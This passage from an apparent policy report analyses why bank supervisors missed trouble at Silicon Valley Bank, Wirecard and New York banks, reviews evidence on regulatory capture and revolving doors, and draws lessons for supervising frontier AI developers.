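Part of the reason is political. In good times, almost everybody wants banks to lend more. When the banking agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in January 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with large losses on commercial property loans.

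Expertise is also scarce. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies more than tripled between 1999 and 2024 after inflation, while the number of OCC examiners grew by about 27%. The work got harder too, since judging how a global bank hedges its risks with derivatives is much more difficult than checking a loan file. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank can spot a hidden danger that the rules have missed.

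Supervisors also hear only about the mistake of being too strict. A bank that thinks an examiner has been unreasonable can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress. If the examiner overlooks a flaw in the bank's risk model, probably nobody will notice until a shock hits the market, perhaps years later. By then the examiner may have moved on.

Tarullo argues that an agency's leaders can make things worse when they try to fix this. They cannot watch every examiner, so they set priorities, which pile up into a checklist. An examiner who drops an item to pursue a hunch risks a reprimand, or a public rebuff that encourages the bank to ignore future requests. Supervisors have told Tarullo over the years that a bank failure seems unlikely and far off, whereas the consequences of departing from the leaders' priorities are immediate. A stricter agency can therefore end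 up with longer lists and less of the judgement that justified having supervisors. It can also pester banks about trivial items while missing a serious danger that isn't on the list. Tarullo finds this explanation more convincing than the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job.

Studies still suggest that intense supervision does better than light supervision. Tarullo accepts that the research as a whole suggests supervision has made banks safer, and he calls it "usually fairly effective". But he argues that this does not show it is effective enough to catch serious weaknesses in banks that follow the rules, and he thinks the failure of three of the 30 largest American banks within weeks of each other in 2023 suggests that it is not. Those failures are a reason not to rely on examiners alone, but the Little Rock case shows the danger of supervising less. Tarullo thinks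 it might be prudent to raise capital requirements moderately to allow for the limits of supervision.

*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that investors and depositors could help discipline banks if they could see supervisors' ratings. Tarullo replies that supervisors often fail because they have not seen a problem, in which case publishing their ratings would not reveal it. Examiners might also move their real criticisms into informal conversations if ratings were public.

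Tarullo's preferred remedy is for an agency to build an AI model that draws on banks' financial data, their communications and the agency's confidential records, and that flags unusual risks. Examiners would have to investigate each flag and record what they decided, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. The model would raise unpopular concerns that examiners might keep quiet about to protect their chances of promotion, and after a failure the records would show who had dismissed the warning. Tarullo admits that this is speculative and would need trial runs. The requirements to investigate and record may matter more than the model, because a Federal Reserve model had already pointed to a possible cash shortage at Silicon Valley Bank, and the public record shows no follow-up.

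### Which findings could apply to AI developers

The most useful finding for AI is that examiners correct firms' own accounts, because a developer has as much discretion in describing a worrying test result as a bank has in describing a doubtful loan. But an AI examiner would find it harder to insist on corrections, without anything like accounting rules to cite. The evidence on in-person visits also seems relevant, since visits added most where outsiders knew least, and investors can learn very little from a developer's share price about whether its models are dangerous.

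The Little Rock episode shows why staffing matters. An AI supervisor with 15 to 20 people per company could lose much of its knowledge of a developer if a handful of them resigned. The supervisor is also likely to be lenient in good times, because that requires only a profitable industry and a public that has not yet suffered a disaster. Tarullo's points about unseen laxity and checklists probably apply more strongly to AI, because nobody has yet thought to list so many of the dangers of new systems.

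Other results depend on features specific to banking. Closing a failing bank early saves money because its losses would otherwise grow, and the insurer can usually sell the bank to a competitor. Shutting down an AI developer would not remove a model that someone had already stolen or published. The finding that closer supervision did not reduce growth or profits comes from lenders, and a few months' delay to a new model could cost a developer far more than a stricter loan policy costs a bank. The 15–25% and 9–10% figures have no obvious equivalent, since AI has no counterpart to the non-performing loan.

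Tarullo's remedy would also be awkward for a supervisor of AI developers. The models best at spotting problems at a frontier developer would probably come from that developer or one of its few rivals, so the agency would have to trust a company's model to assess that company or its rivals, or use a weaker tool.

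## Why did supervisors miss trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, Wirecard and large New York banks?

The statistical studies suggest that supervision helps on average, but they cannot show what examiners knew at a given time or why they did not act on it. Official inquiries often can, because investigators read letters and internal papers that the law normally keeps secret. The Federal Reserve (2023) published some of this material after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed. Inquiries cover only failures, but they record what staff proposed at the time, which is much better evidence than hindsight.

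### Silicon Valley Bank: plenty of findings, little action

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. As investors poured money into start-ups, the start-ups deposited the cash at SVB. The bank's assets rose from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. Federal insurance normally covers only the first $250,000 of a customer's deposits, and about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured by the end of 2022. That figure comes from the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). (The OIG, or Office of Inspector General, is the Fed's internal watchdog.)

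SVB put much of this cash into government-backed bonds, many of which would not mature for more than five years. These bonds carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better return on new ones. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its equity if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. By the end of 2022, SVB's losses on the bonds it classified this way had reached about $15.2 billion, almost as much as its equity of $15.5 billion. SVB could keep holding the bonds while depositors stayed, but if too many left, it would have to sell them and take the losses.

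Supervisors noticed most of the individual problems, often years before the collapse.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits came from a narrow group of customers and could leave at short notice | Issued a finding, but gave the bank the top rating for access to cash |
| February 2021 | Technology controls were weak | Planned a memorandum of understanding, then dropped it |
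| November 2021 | Planning for a cash shortage was poor | Issued six findings and postponed a downgrade |
| June 2022 | SVB's unrealised losses were among the largest at any bank | Put its parent company on a watch list |
| August 2022 | The board and risk managers were ineffective | Cut the management and overall ratings to 3 and began work on a new memorandum |
| November 2022 | The bank's model of interest-rate risk was unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade for early 2023 |
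| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had exceeded the bank's capital | Briefed the Fed's governors, using SVB as an example |

SVB also made its risks look smaller by changing its assumptions. It had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it assumed that its deposits would stay for longer, which lowered the measured risk but left its bonds and deposits unchanged. Large banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe withdrawals, as estimated by their own stress tests. SVB was about $18 billion short at the end of August 2022. In October it changed its assumptions in ways that cut the requirement by roughly $13 billion.

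Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to review them in 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company), they had also accepted SVB's description of the 30-day shortfall as "operational". The Fed's reviewers concluded that the shortfall was an apparent breach of a binding rule and justified an urgent finding.

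Supervisors were just as patient when SVB had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. A Fed regulation requires a bank of SVB's size to have one, but supervisors chose not to cite a violation because the bank was looking for a suitable replacement. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new to the bank, ran risk management.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Its customers, many of whom knew one another and shared investors, panicked and withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits. They asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning. Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, had lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008. When SVB failed, its official overall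 rating was still 3, a grade for banks that raise some concern but are unlikely to fail, and its ratings for access to cash and interest-rate risk were satisfactory.

### Why the examiners were slow

In 2018 Congress raised the size at which tougher rules automatically applied to banks, and the Fed then raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. In the meantime, examiners used methods designed for smaller banks. For 2019, a Fed formula suggested that they spend 4,870 hours on SVB, including 3,920 on its loans, which did not cause its collapse, and 50 on its access to cash. Although the bank was growing rapidly, scheduled hours on SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because the Fed paused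 some examinations during the pandemic.

The Fed didn't begin building a large-bank team for SVB until 2021, and the team was not fully staffed until August 2022. In that time, SVB's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion. Officials had also worried about seeming to impose large-bank standards too early, so the more experienced examiners did not take part in SVB's examinations before it qualified as a large bank.

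Late in 2021, the Fed's new supervisory team for Silicon Valley Bank proposed lowering the bank's rating for access to cash and discussed lowering its rating for management. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided to wait for more evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The new ratings came out in August 2022, and the memorandum that followed was still a draft when the bank failed seven months later. Fed staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this, but staff had inferred it from internal discussions and their superiors' behavior.

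The Fed's managers in Washington did not notice problems in the San Francisco Fed's work. Every year from 2019 to 2022, they rated its supervision of large and regional banks "Strong" or "Effective". The Federal Reserve later disclosed that in 2022 they had praised the team supervising SVB for its superior ability.

More staff would not necessarily have saved SVB. By December 2022 its supervisory team had 15 full-time members, plus five specialists in financial resilience, about the size of the teams suggested earlier for each AI developer. Supervisors spent 24,719 hours on the bank that year, more than three times as many as in 2019. The larger team produced many more findings, and better ones, but did not get to the biggest problem, interest-rate risk, in time. Supervisors had discussed a full examination of it but postponed it until 2023 because they wanted to deal with governance and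 access to cash first.

Jeremy Newell, who represented the Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' lobby group, argued that examiners had not ranked their findings or aimed them at the financial risks that brought SVB down. He also said they had failed to enforce rules they knew the bank was breaking (testimony published by the House Oversight Committee, 2023). A bank lobbyist has reason to blame supervisors rather than weak rules, but the Fed's list of the 31 findings open at the time of the collapse supports his account fairly well. By a rough count, 15 were about technology, data security or outside suppliers, six were about access to cash, and one was about interest-rate risk. The oldest had been open since June 2019.

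According to the inspector general, Silicon Valley Bank's small-bank examiners saw weak risk management but discounted it because the bank was making money. The large-bank examiners concentrated on risk management and paid too little attention to the bank's worsening finances. An AI supervisor could repeat either mistake, by trusting a developer whose models have caused no harm so far, or by concentrating on improving the developer's procedures while a dangerous model is in use.

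SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB. Reserve Bank directors are not allowed to take part in supervision, and the Federal Reserve OIG heard no evidence that Becker had influenced it. When officials discussed downgrading the bank, they considered removing him from the board but decided against it, partly because this might have revealed the secret ratings. The arrangement looked bad, but there's no sign that it caused the delays.

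### Wirecard: the supervisor went after the critics

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's leading share index, in 2018. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in trustee accounts was missing, and it filed for insolvency three days later. Much of its reported profit came from countries where it said partner companies processed card payments on its behalf and paid commission into the trustee accounts. This arrangement made fraud easier to hide, because the evidence that the business existed came largely from the partners and trustees.

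BaFin, the German financial regulator, supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but not the group as a whole. It treated the parent as a technology company rather than a financial holding company, so no team followed the group's business the way a Fed team follows a large bank. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), was responsible for checking the group's published accounts. BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, and it received too little information from FREP to form any.

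The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, reviewed how both bodies had handled Wirecard's accounts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that FREP had examined the 2014 accounts without enough scepticism about allegations from the press and whistleblowers. Despite further allegations, FREP did not examine the next three years' accounts, and BaFin did not ask it to. Confidentiality rules sometimes stopped the two bodies from sharing information. BaFin's own accounts staff sometimes missed press articles that had made Wirecard's share price fall sharply. ESMA judged that both organisations had enough skilled staff, so the case is evidence against the idea that supervisors fail mainly for lack of money or talent.

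Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, was the whistleblower who did most to expose the fraud. In 2018 Gill helped start an internal investigation into allegations that colleagues had forged contracts and invented transactions. Senior managers in Germany took control of the investigation, and Gill left under pressure that year. Gill's mother contacted journalists, and Gill then gave documents to the Financial Times, which began publishing its findings in January 2019. The newspaper's Dan McCrum had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015.

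BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, which ESMA considered the right decision. But on 18 February 2019 BaFin also banned investors for two months from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard, which profit when its share price falls. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several people, including two Financial Times journalists, over suspected market manipulation. Munich prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

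BaFin had some reason for its suspicion. Short sellers had bet against Wirecard before an anonymous report attacking it appeared in 2016, and people who bet on a falling price have a motive to spread damaging stories, though the stories may still be true. A German parliamentary inquiry later heard that the warning of a new attack on the share price had come partly from Wirecard itself, by way of the Munich prosecutors. BaFin had relied on the company's account of its critics when it should have been finding out whether they were right. FREP and BaFin did not extend their examination to the suspect partner business until October 2019, although the press had made serious allegations about it early that year.

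Only an outside audit settled the matter. Wirecard commissioned a special audit from KPMG in October 2019, after the Financial Times published more internal documents. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify most of the profits from the partner business. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts that June, when banks in the Philippines said documents showing the missing money were false.

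Some members of the BaFin team that investigated market abuse had been trading in Wirecard shares, even though their job included collecting market intelligence about the company. BaFin did not know which shares its employees owned, which ESMA considered a weakness in its controls. ESMA also saw a risk of political influence because BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered.

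ESMA reviewed only how the authorities checked company accounts, which left out the most troubling part of BaFin's conduct, the short-selling ban and the complaint. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, regretted that the review had not looked at how BaFin handled the newspaper's warnings. In *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, Giegold (2020), a Green member of the European Parliament, also called the framework for such reviews narrow. ESMA was in an awkward position because it had issued a favourable opinion on the ban in February 2019.

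BaFin's president left office in January 2021, and Germany later abolished the two-tier system and gave BaFin sole responsibility for examining company accounts. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, went on trial in Munich in December 2022, charged with fraud, market manipulation and false accounting. He denies the charges and says others stole real money from a real business. By the autumn of 2025, the court had not reached a verdict. Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer, fled in 2020. How the fraud worked and who knew about it therefore remained partly in dispute. The criticisms of BaFin do not depend on the verdict.

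### New York: reluctance to confront the banks

The best-known accusations of capture in bank supervision concern the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not prevented the excesses that led to the 2008 crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which they avoided confrontation, looked for consensus, feared contradicting their superiors and deferred too much to the banks. One interviewee said they saw capture set in within weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring more outspoken experts and encouraging them to disagree.

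Beim's report was confidential until the official inquiry into the financial crisis released it in 2011. It relied on interviews, so it is a better guide to what supervisors thought of their own institution than to how often deference changed decisions. It is still unusually good evidence, because the New York Fed commissioned it and had little to gain from such an unflattering result.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, as it expanded after the financial crisis. In late 2011 she joined the team supervising Goldman Sachs, to check the bank's legal and compliance arrangements. Goldman had advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a large stake in Kinder Morgan. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. According to Segarra, a senior supervisor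 pressed her to change this conclusion, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 after she refused.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014. In one case, supervisors were uneasy about a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares temporarily, which helped Santander's capital position. The senior supervisor considered the deal legal but shady. The deal's documents seemed to require the Fed's approval, and the team planned to ask Goldman whether it had obtained it. They asked only near the end of a meeting, and gently. Afterwards one colleague suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not a criticism of the firm.

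The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its integrity and said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. Goldman said it had a policy on conflicts. A federal judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, largely because the guidance Goldman had allegedly ignored was not a law or regulation covered by the whistleblower statute, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The courts therefore never established why the New York Fed had dismissed Segarra. Journalists also chose which parts of the recordings to publish, and a polite question to a bank does not necessarily mean that an examiner has given in.

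Even so, the recordings seem to fit Beim's description closely, two years after the New York Fed received it. The disagreement over the conflicts policy also shows how much power managers have over a finding before the firm sees it. They can soften it for good reasons, such as weak evidence, or to avoid an argument. Outsiders can't tell which, because the draft and the reasons for changing it are confidential.

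The losses at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 had less to do with deference. Traders in London, working for the office that invested the bank's spare cash, built up positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to the financial health of other companies. The positions were so large that others in the market nicknamed one trader the "London Whale". JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion and later paid about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

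The Fed's inspector general reported in October 2014 that New York Fed staff had spotted risks in this office years earlier. They planned or recommended examinations of it between 2008 and 2010, but none took place. The New York Fed also failed to discuss its plans with the OCC, the main supervisor of JPMorgan's national bank. A reorganisation in 2011 then replaced many members of the team, who took their knowledge of the office with them. The inspector general did not claim that an examination would have uncovered the trades. At first the public saw only a short summary of the report, because the rest contained confidential supervisory information.

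Senate investigators found in 2013 that the OCC had also missed a warning at JPMorgan. In January 2012 the bank's London office kept breaking a limit on its estimated daily losses. JPMorgan then adopted a new model that roughly halved the estimate, which ended the breach. The bank had told the OCC about the change in advance, and the OCC did not challenge it.

JPMorgan and SVB each ended a breach of a risk limit by changing how they measured the risk, and supervisors knew both times. AI developers can do the same, because they generally set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and choose the tests that show whether a model has crossed them. A developer may have good scientific reasons to revise a test, just as a bank may have good reasons to revise a risk model. But if the revision turns a failure into a pass, an examiner should review it before the company relies on it, without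 waiting for the next scheduled review.

### Sorting the causes

All these cases ended with a supervisor failing to act in time, but for different reasons.

| Cause | Silicon Valley Bank | Wirecard | New York banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known but not acted on | Strong evidence: postponed downgrades and an unenforced rule | Some: FREP and BaFin did little with press allegations for years | Strong at JPMorgan, where planned examinations never happened |
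| Outside the regulator's perimeter | Partly: a higher threshold delayed tougher supervision | Strong: no one supervised the whole group | Little evidence |
| Deference | Mostly to other officials and to political leaders | Strong: BaFin accepted the company's account of its critics | Strong in Beim's interviews, disputed at Goldman |
| Thin expertise | Strong until 2021: examiners knew mainly smaller banks | Little evidence, according to ESMA | Some at JPMorgan, after staff turnover |

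The evidence that supervisors had adopted the banks' outlook is strongest at the New York Fed, where staff described it to Beim and Segarra's recordings captured examples. Neither source shows how much harm it did. Even for the JPMorgan losses, where one might look for such harm, the inspector general attributed the supervisors' failure to poor planning, poor coordination and staff turnover.

Wirecard is harder to classify. BaFin served the company's interests by using its powers against Wirecard's critics while the company was apparently inventing much of its profit. But nobody has shown that Wirecard bribed BaFin or controlled its decisions. Pride in a rare German technology success and a sincere belief in a plot by short sellers could have produced the same result. Some BaFin staff traded Wirecard shares, which shows that they had a financial interest in the company but not that it changed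 any decision. Capture seems a reasonable description of the outcome, though the motives are unproven. An effective regulator should guard against both improper influence and sincere misjudgment, since either can lead to losses for investors.

SVB does not seem to have captured its examiners. The Fed's reviewers found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors, and examiners kept issuing findings that the bank disliked. They hesitated because they expected their superiors not to back them. Those superiors were following a policy of lighter regulation that banks, including SVB, had lobbied for. In 2015 SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the size threshold for the tougher rules, arguing that SVB did not pose the kind of risk they were meant to prevent. Industry influence on the rules therefore helps explain the failure, even if examiners stayed independent of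 the bank. That influence might be hard to distinguish from ordinary democratic politics, as the 2018 law that raised the threshold passed Congress with votes from both parties.

The Fed's review also involved a conflict of interest, because Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, ordered it and it criticised his predecessor's policies. The inspector general independently confirmed the staff shortages and the pressure to supervise banks below the new threshold more lightly. But the most damaging delays, in late 2022, happened after Barr took office. Tarullo notes that the shortcomings at the three banks that failed in 2023 lasted for years, under appointees of both Republican and Democratic presidents.

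### How much is hindsight?

Ignored memos look more like warnings after a bank has failed. SVB had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks, which survived with around ten each. A supervisor who treated every open finding as an emergency would have restricted many sound banks. SVB's bonds were also among the world's safest assets in the usual sense that they were unlikely to default, and no large bank had ever lost deposits so quickly. Tarullo adds that the goal of supervision is so vague that people can blame almost any failure partly on supervisors.

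The inspector general acknowledged writing about SVB with the benefit of hindsight, and ESMA's reviewers challenged one another about hindsight as they worked. The safest criticisms are those that someone made at the time. Examiners proposed a downgrade of SVB in 2021, and the Fed's own surveillance staff singled out its bond losses in June 2022. The Financial Times described Wirecard's suspicious accounts more than a year before the collapse, and New York Fed staff recommended examining JPMorgan's investment office before it made the losing trades. In each case, somebody had the right concern and the institution set it aside. Supervisors deserve much less blame for failing to foresee the speed of the run on SVB, which surprised almost everyone.

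Hiring more or better examiners would not have been enough in most of these cases, because supervisors often already employed people with the right concern. Automatic restrictions that did not require examiners to build a consensus first might have helped. For instance, a law could require a firm that breaks a binding safety rule to accept a specified restriction after 60 days unless a named official waives it in writing. An official who chose to wait would then have to explain why. SVB's apparent breach of the 30-day cash rule began in July 2022, so such a restriction could have taken effect six months before the run.

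This approach would work only for rules clear enough that a breach is easy to identify, and frontier AI has few of those. A fixed deadline would also sometimes restrict a safe firm over a technicality, and companies would lobby for easy waivers. It would not have helped with Wirecard, because nobody was supervising the group closely enough to find a breach. An AI supervisor might face a similar gap if a subsidiary trains models, or a partner runs them, and the law does not treat that company as part of the developer.

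## How does regulatory capture happen, and how strong is the evidence?

BaFin protected Wirecard from its critics, and New York Fed examiners hesitated to confront the banks, but the reasons are unclear in both cases. Scholars have described several ways a regulator can come to serve the firms it oversees. The most notorious is the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry, which scholars have tested by studying the careers of thousands of officials.

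### How firms get their way

According to the oldest theory, industries often want regulation because a government can keep out their rivals and they cannot. The Chicago economist George Stigler made this argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), pointing out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. The existing airlines gained a great deal, while each passenger lost only a little on each ticket and had little reason to campaign against the policy. In AI, the equivalent might be a licence that cost $50 million. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up could not.

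Firms may also want a lax regulator, and they have several ways to get one. An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid offending it. A regulator that gets its facts from a company may come to see problems as the company describes them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed a former congressional staffer who compared technical debates with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where the other side always has more of them.

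Cultural capture does not depend on favours. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official captured in this way sincerely believes that what suits the industry suits the public, so a ban on gifts or job offers would not prevent it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, may be a similar case. Shareholders who think a company has misled them can sue it, and their lawyers do much the same work as the SEC's enforcement division. Yet an article in ProMarket found that none of the enforcement lawyers its author identified in 2015 had left to represent shareholders in such cases, and only five of those identified in 2019 had done so before joining the SEC. This suggests that the SEC's lawyers belong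 to the same professional world as the lawyers who defend companies, but it does not show that they treat companies more gently.

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review of the OCC by Congress's audit agency, also identifies political pressure and funding as risks. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can switch regulators by changing its charter. An AI supervisor could also be funded by fees, but it would avoid the worst of this problem if the fees were compulsory and developers could not choose another agency.

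### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people allege regulatory capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they say anyone alleging it should identify what policy would have served the public, and show that actual policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should.

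Suppose an AI supervisor lets a developer release a model after the developer argues that a test with worrying results was flawed. To show that this was capture, critics would need to know whether the test really was flawed, whether the supervisor usually gave way in such disputes, and whether the developer's pressure was the reason. Confidentiality would hide most of this evidence. People also disagree about what the public interest is. The policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm had broad support.

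Wirecard comes fairly close to meeting the test. The New York Fed does not, because nobody has shown how far deference changed its decisions.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

In 2001 the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later its enforcement director took a job there. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes the episode but warns that such anecdotes prove little. The bank could have been rewarding a favour, or it could have wanted someone who understood the rules. Before leaving, an official who hopes for a reward will be lenient, while one who wants to advertise their skill may be unusually tough.

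deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, compared these predictions using 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

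SEC lawyers who left for private firms had generally been at least as tough as those who stayed, and those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher still. Damages were 28% higher, and the chief executive was 7.4% more likely to be charged, when the firm's specialisation in SEC defence was at the 75th percentile rather than in the middle of the range. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency, but only on some measures. The study had no data on cases that the SEC investigated and then dropped, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

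Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They measured strictness by counting the most severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi suggest that banks hired regulators for their knowledge of the rules, an explanation they call "regulatory schooling".

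That explanation is also worrying, because it gives officials a reason to favour complicated rules that make their knowledge valuable. The study is also a weak test for individual favours. When enforcement rises, every bank wants people who know the rules, but the most lenient examiners could still be getting the best offers. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such distortions, but they cite earlier work finding that state bank regulators who gave harsher ratings were more likely to leave for private jobs.

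*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied executives at American financial firms between 2001 and 2015. It found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to its industry, when the firm announced that it had hired a former regulator. Investors would welcome either influence or expertise, so this result alone is weak evidence of capture.

But the firms also became safer. Firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average in the quarter after the hire, and firms borrowed less. These changes did not follow hires from agencies that didn't regulate the firm. Firms also did not face noticeably fewer penalties in the two years before or after a hire. However, *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* could count only public penalties, and bank supervisors work mostly through confidential findings. It therefore concludes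 only that any trading of favours is not flagrant.

The best evidence that officials do favours for future employers comes from outside finance. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether to grant patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more to other likely employers, especially in years when those firms were hiring. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the extra patents were of lower quality. A preference for talented applicants would not easily explain this.

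Former officials can also influence the colleagues they leave behind. When SEC staff question a company's published filings, they send it a comment letter, and the company may have to amend them. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of issuing an amendment than companies using other lawyers. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for this difference, which suggests that personal contacts matter, though these lawyers would also know more about the staff's current concerns. Former SEC employees often represent clients before the agency. *Dangerous Liaisons* (Project On Government Oversight, 2013) counted almost 2,000 notices from 2001 to 2010 in which more than 400 former employees said they planned to do so.

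*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, found some of each effect in a much larger sample, of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. Companies were more likely to win government contracts after hiring an official who had left office within the previous two years. This fits the idea that they hired the officials for their knowledge, but these companies were also more likely to renegotiate the simpler contracts at the government's expense.

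These results probably differ partly because the jobs differ. Trial lawyers work in public against firms that might later hire them, so winning shows those firms their skill. Patent examiners make many routine decisions that few outsiders check, and an undeserved approval is hard to tell from a deserved one. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on the SEC inconclusive, which still seems fair for the SEC and for banking.

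An AI examiner's position would be somewhere between a patent examiner's and a trial lawyer's. Developers would want to hire good examiners for their technical skill, which rewards rigour. But an examiner's findings would be confidential, only five to ten companies would be hiring, and a lenient decision might go unnoticed for years. In those respects the job looks more like a patent examiner's, so an AI supervisor shouldn't be much reassured by the studies of trial lawyers.

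### Industry influence on AI policy

For the most detailed study of capture in AI policy, Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American researchers, think-tank staff or advocates. Two had worked in Congress, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
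|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win a race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research that needs the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Social and technical status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to admired executives |
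| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would shut out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. One expert said companies had no interest in using regulation to protect their markets because they had not yet found a way to make money, a reason that no longer applies.

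The counts show which channels the experts thought important, not how much each one changed policy. The interviewers recruited partly through referrals, and they may have prompted some answers by showing people a list of channels before asking which mattered. Nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI at the time, so the study provides almost no evidence about capture of examiners. One expert did compare AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

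Staff have moved in both directions between developers and the government institutes that test their models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. These moves are not evidence that anyone did a favour, and the institutes could hardly have tested frontier models without such people. Outside evaluators checking a supervisor's work would probably recruit from the same small group.

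The developers' lobbying budgets are growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Much more money is going into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. The industry is trying to shape the rules, but companies disagree about what they should be.

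### Is asking for regulation a form of capture?

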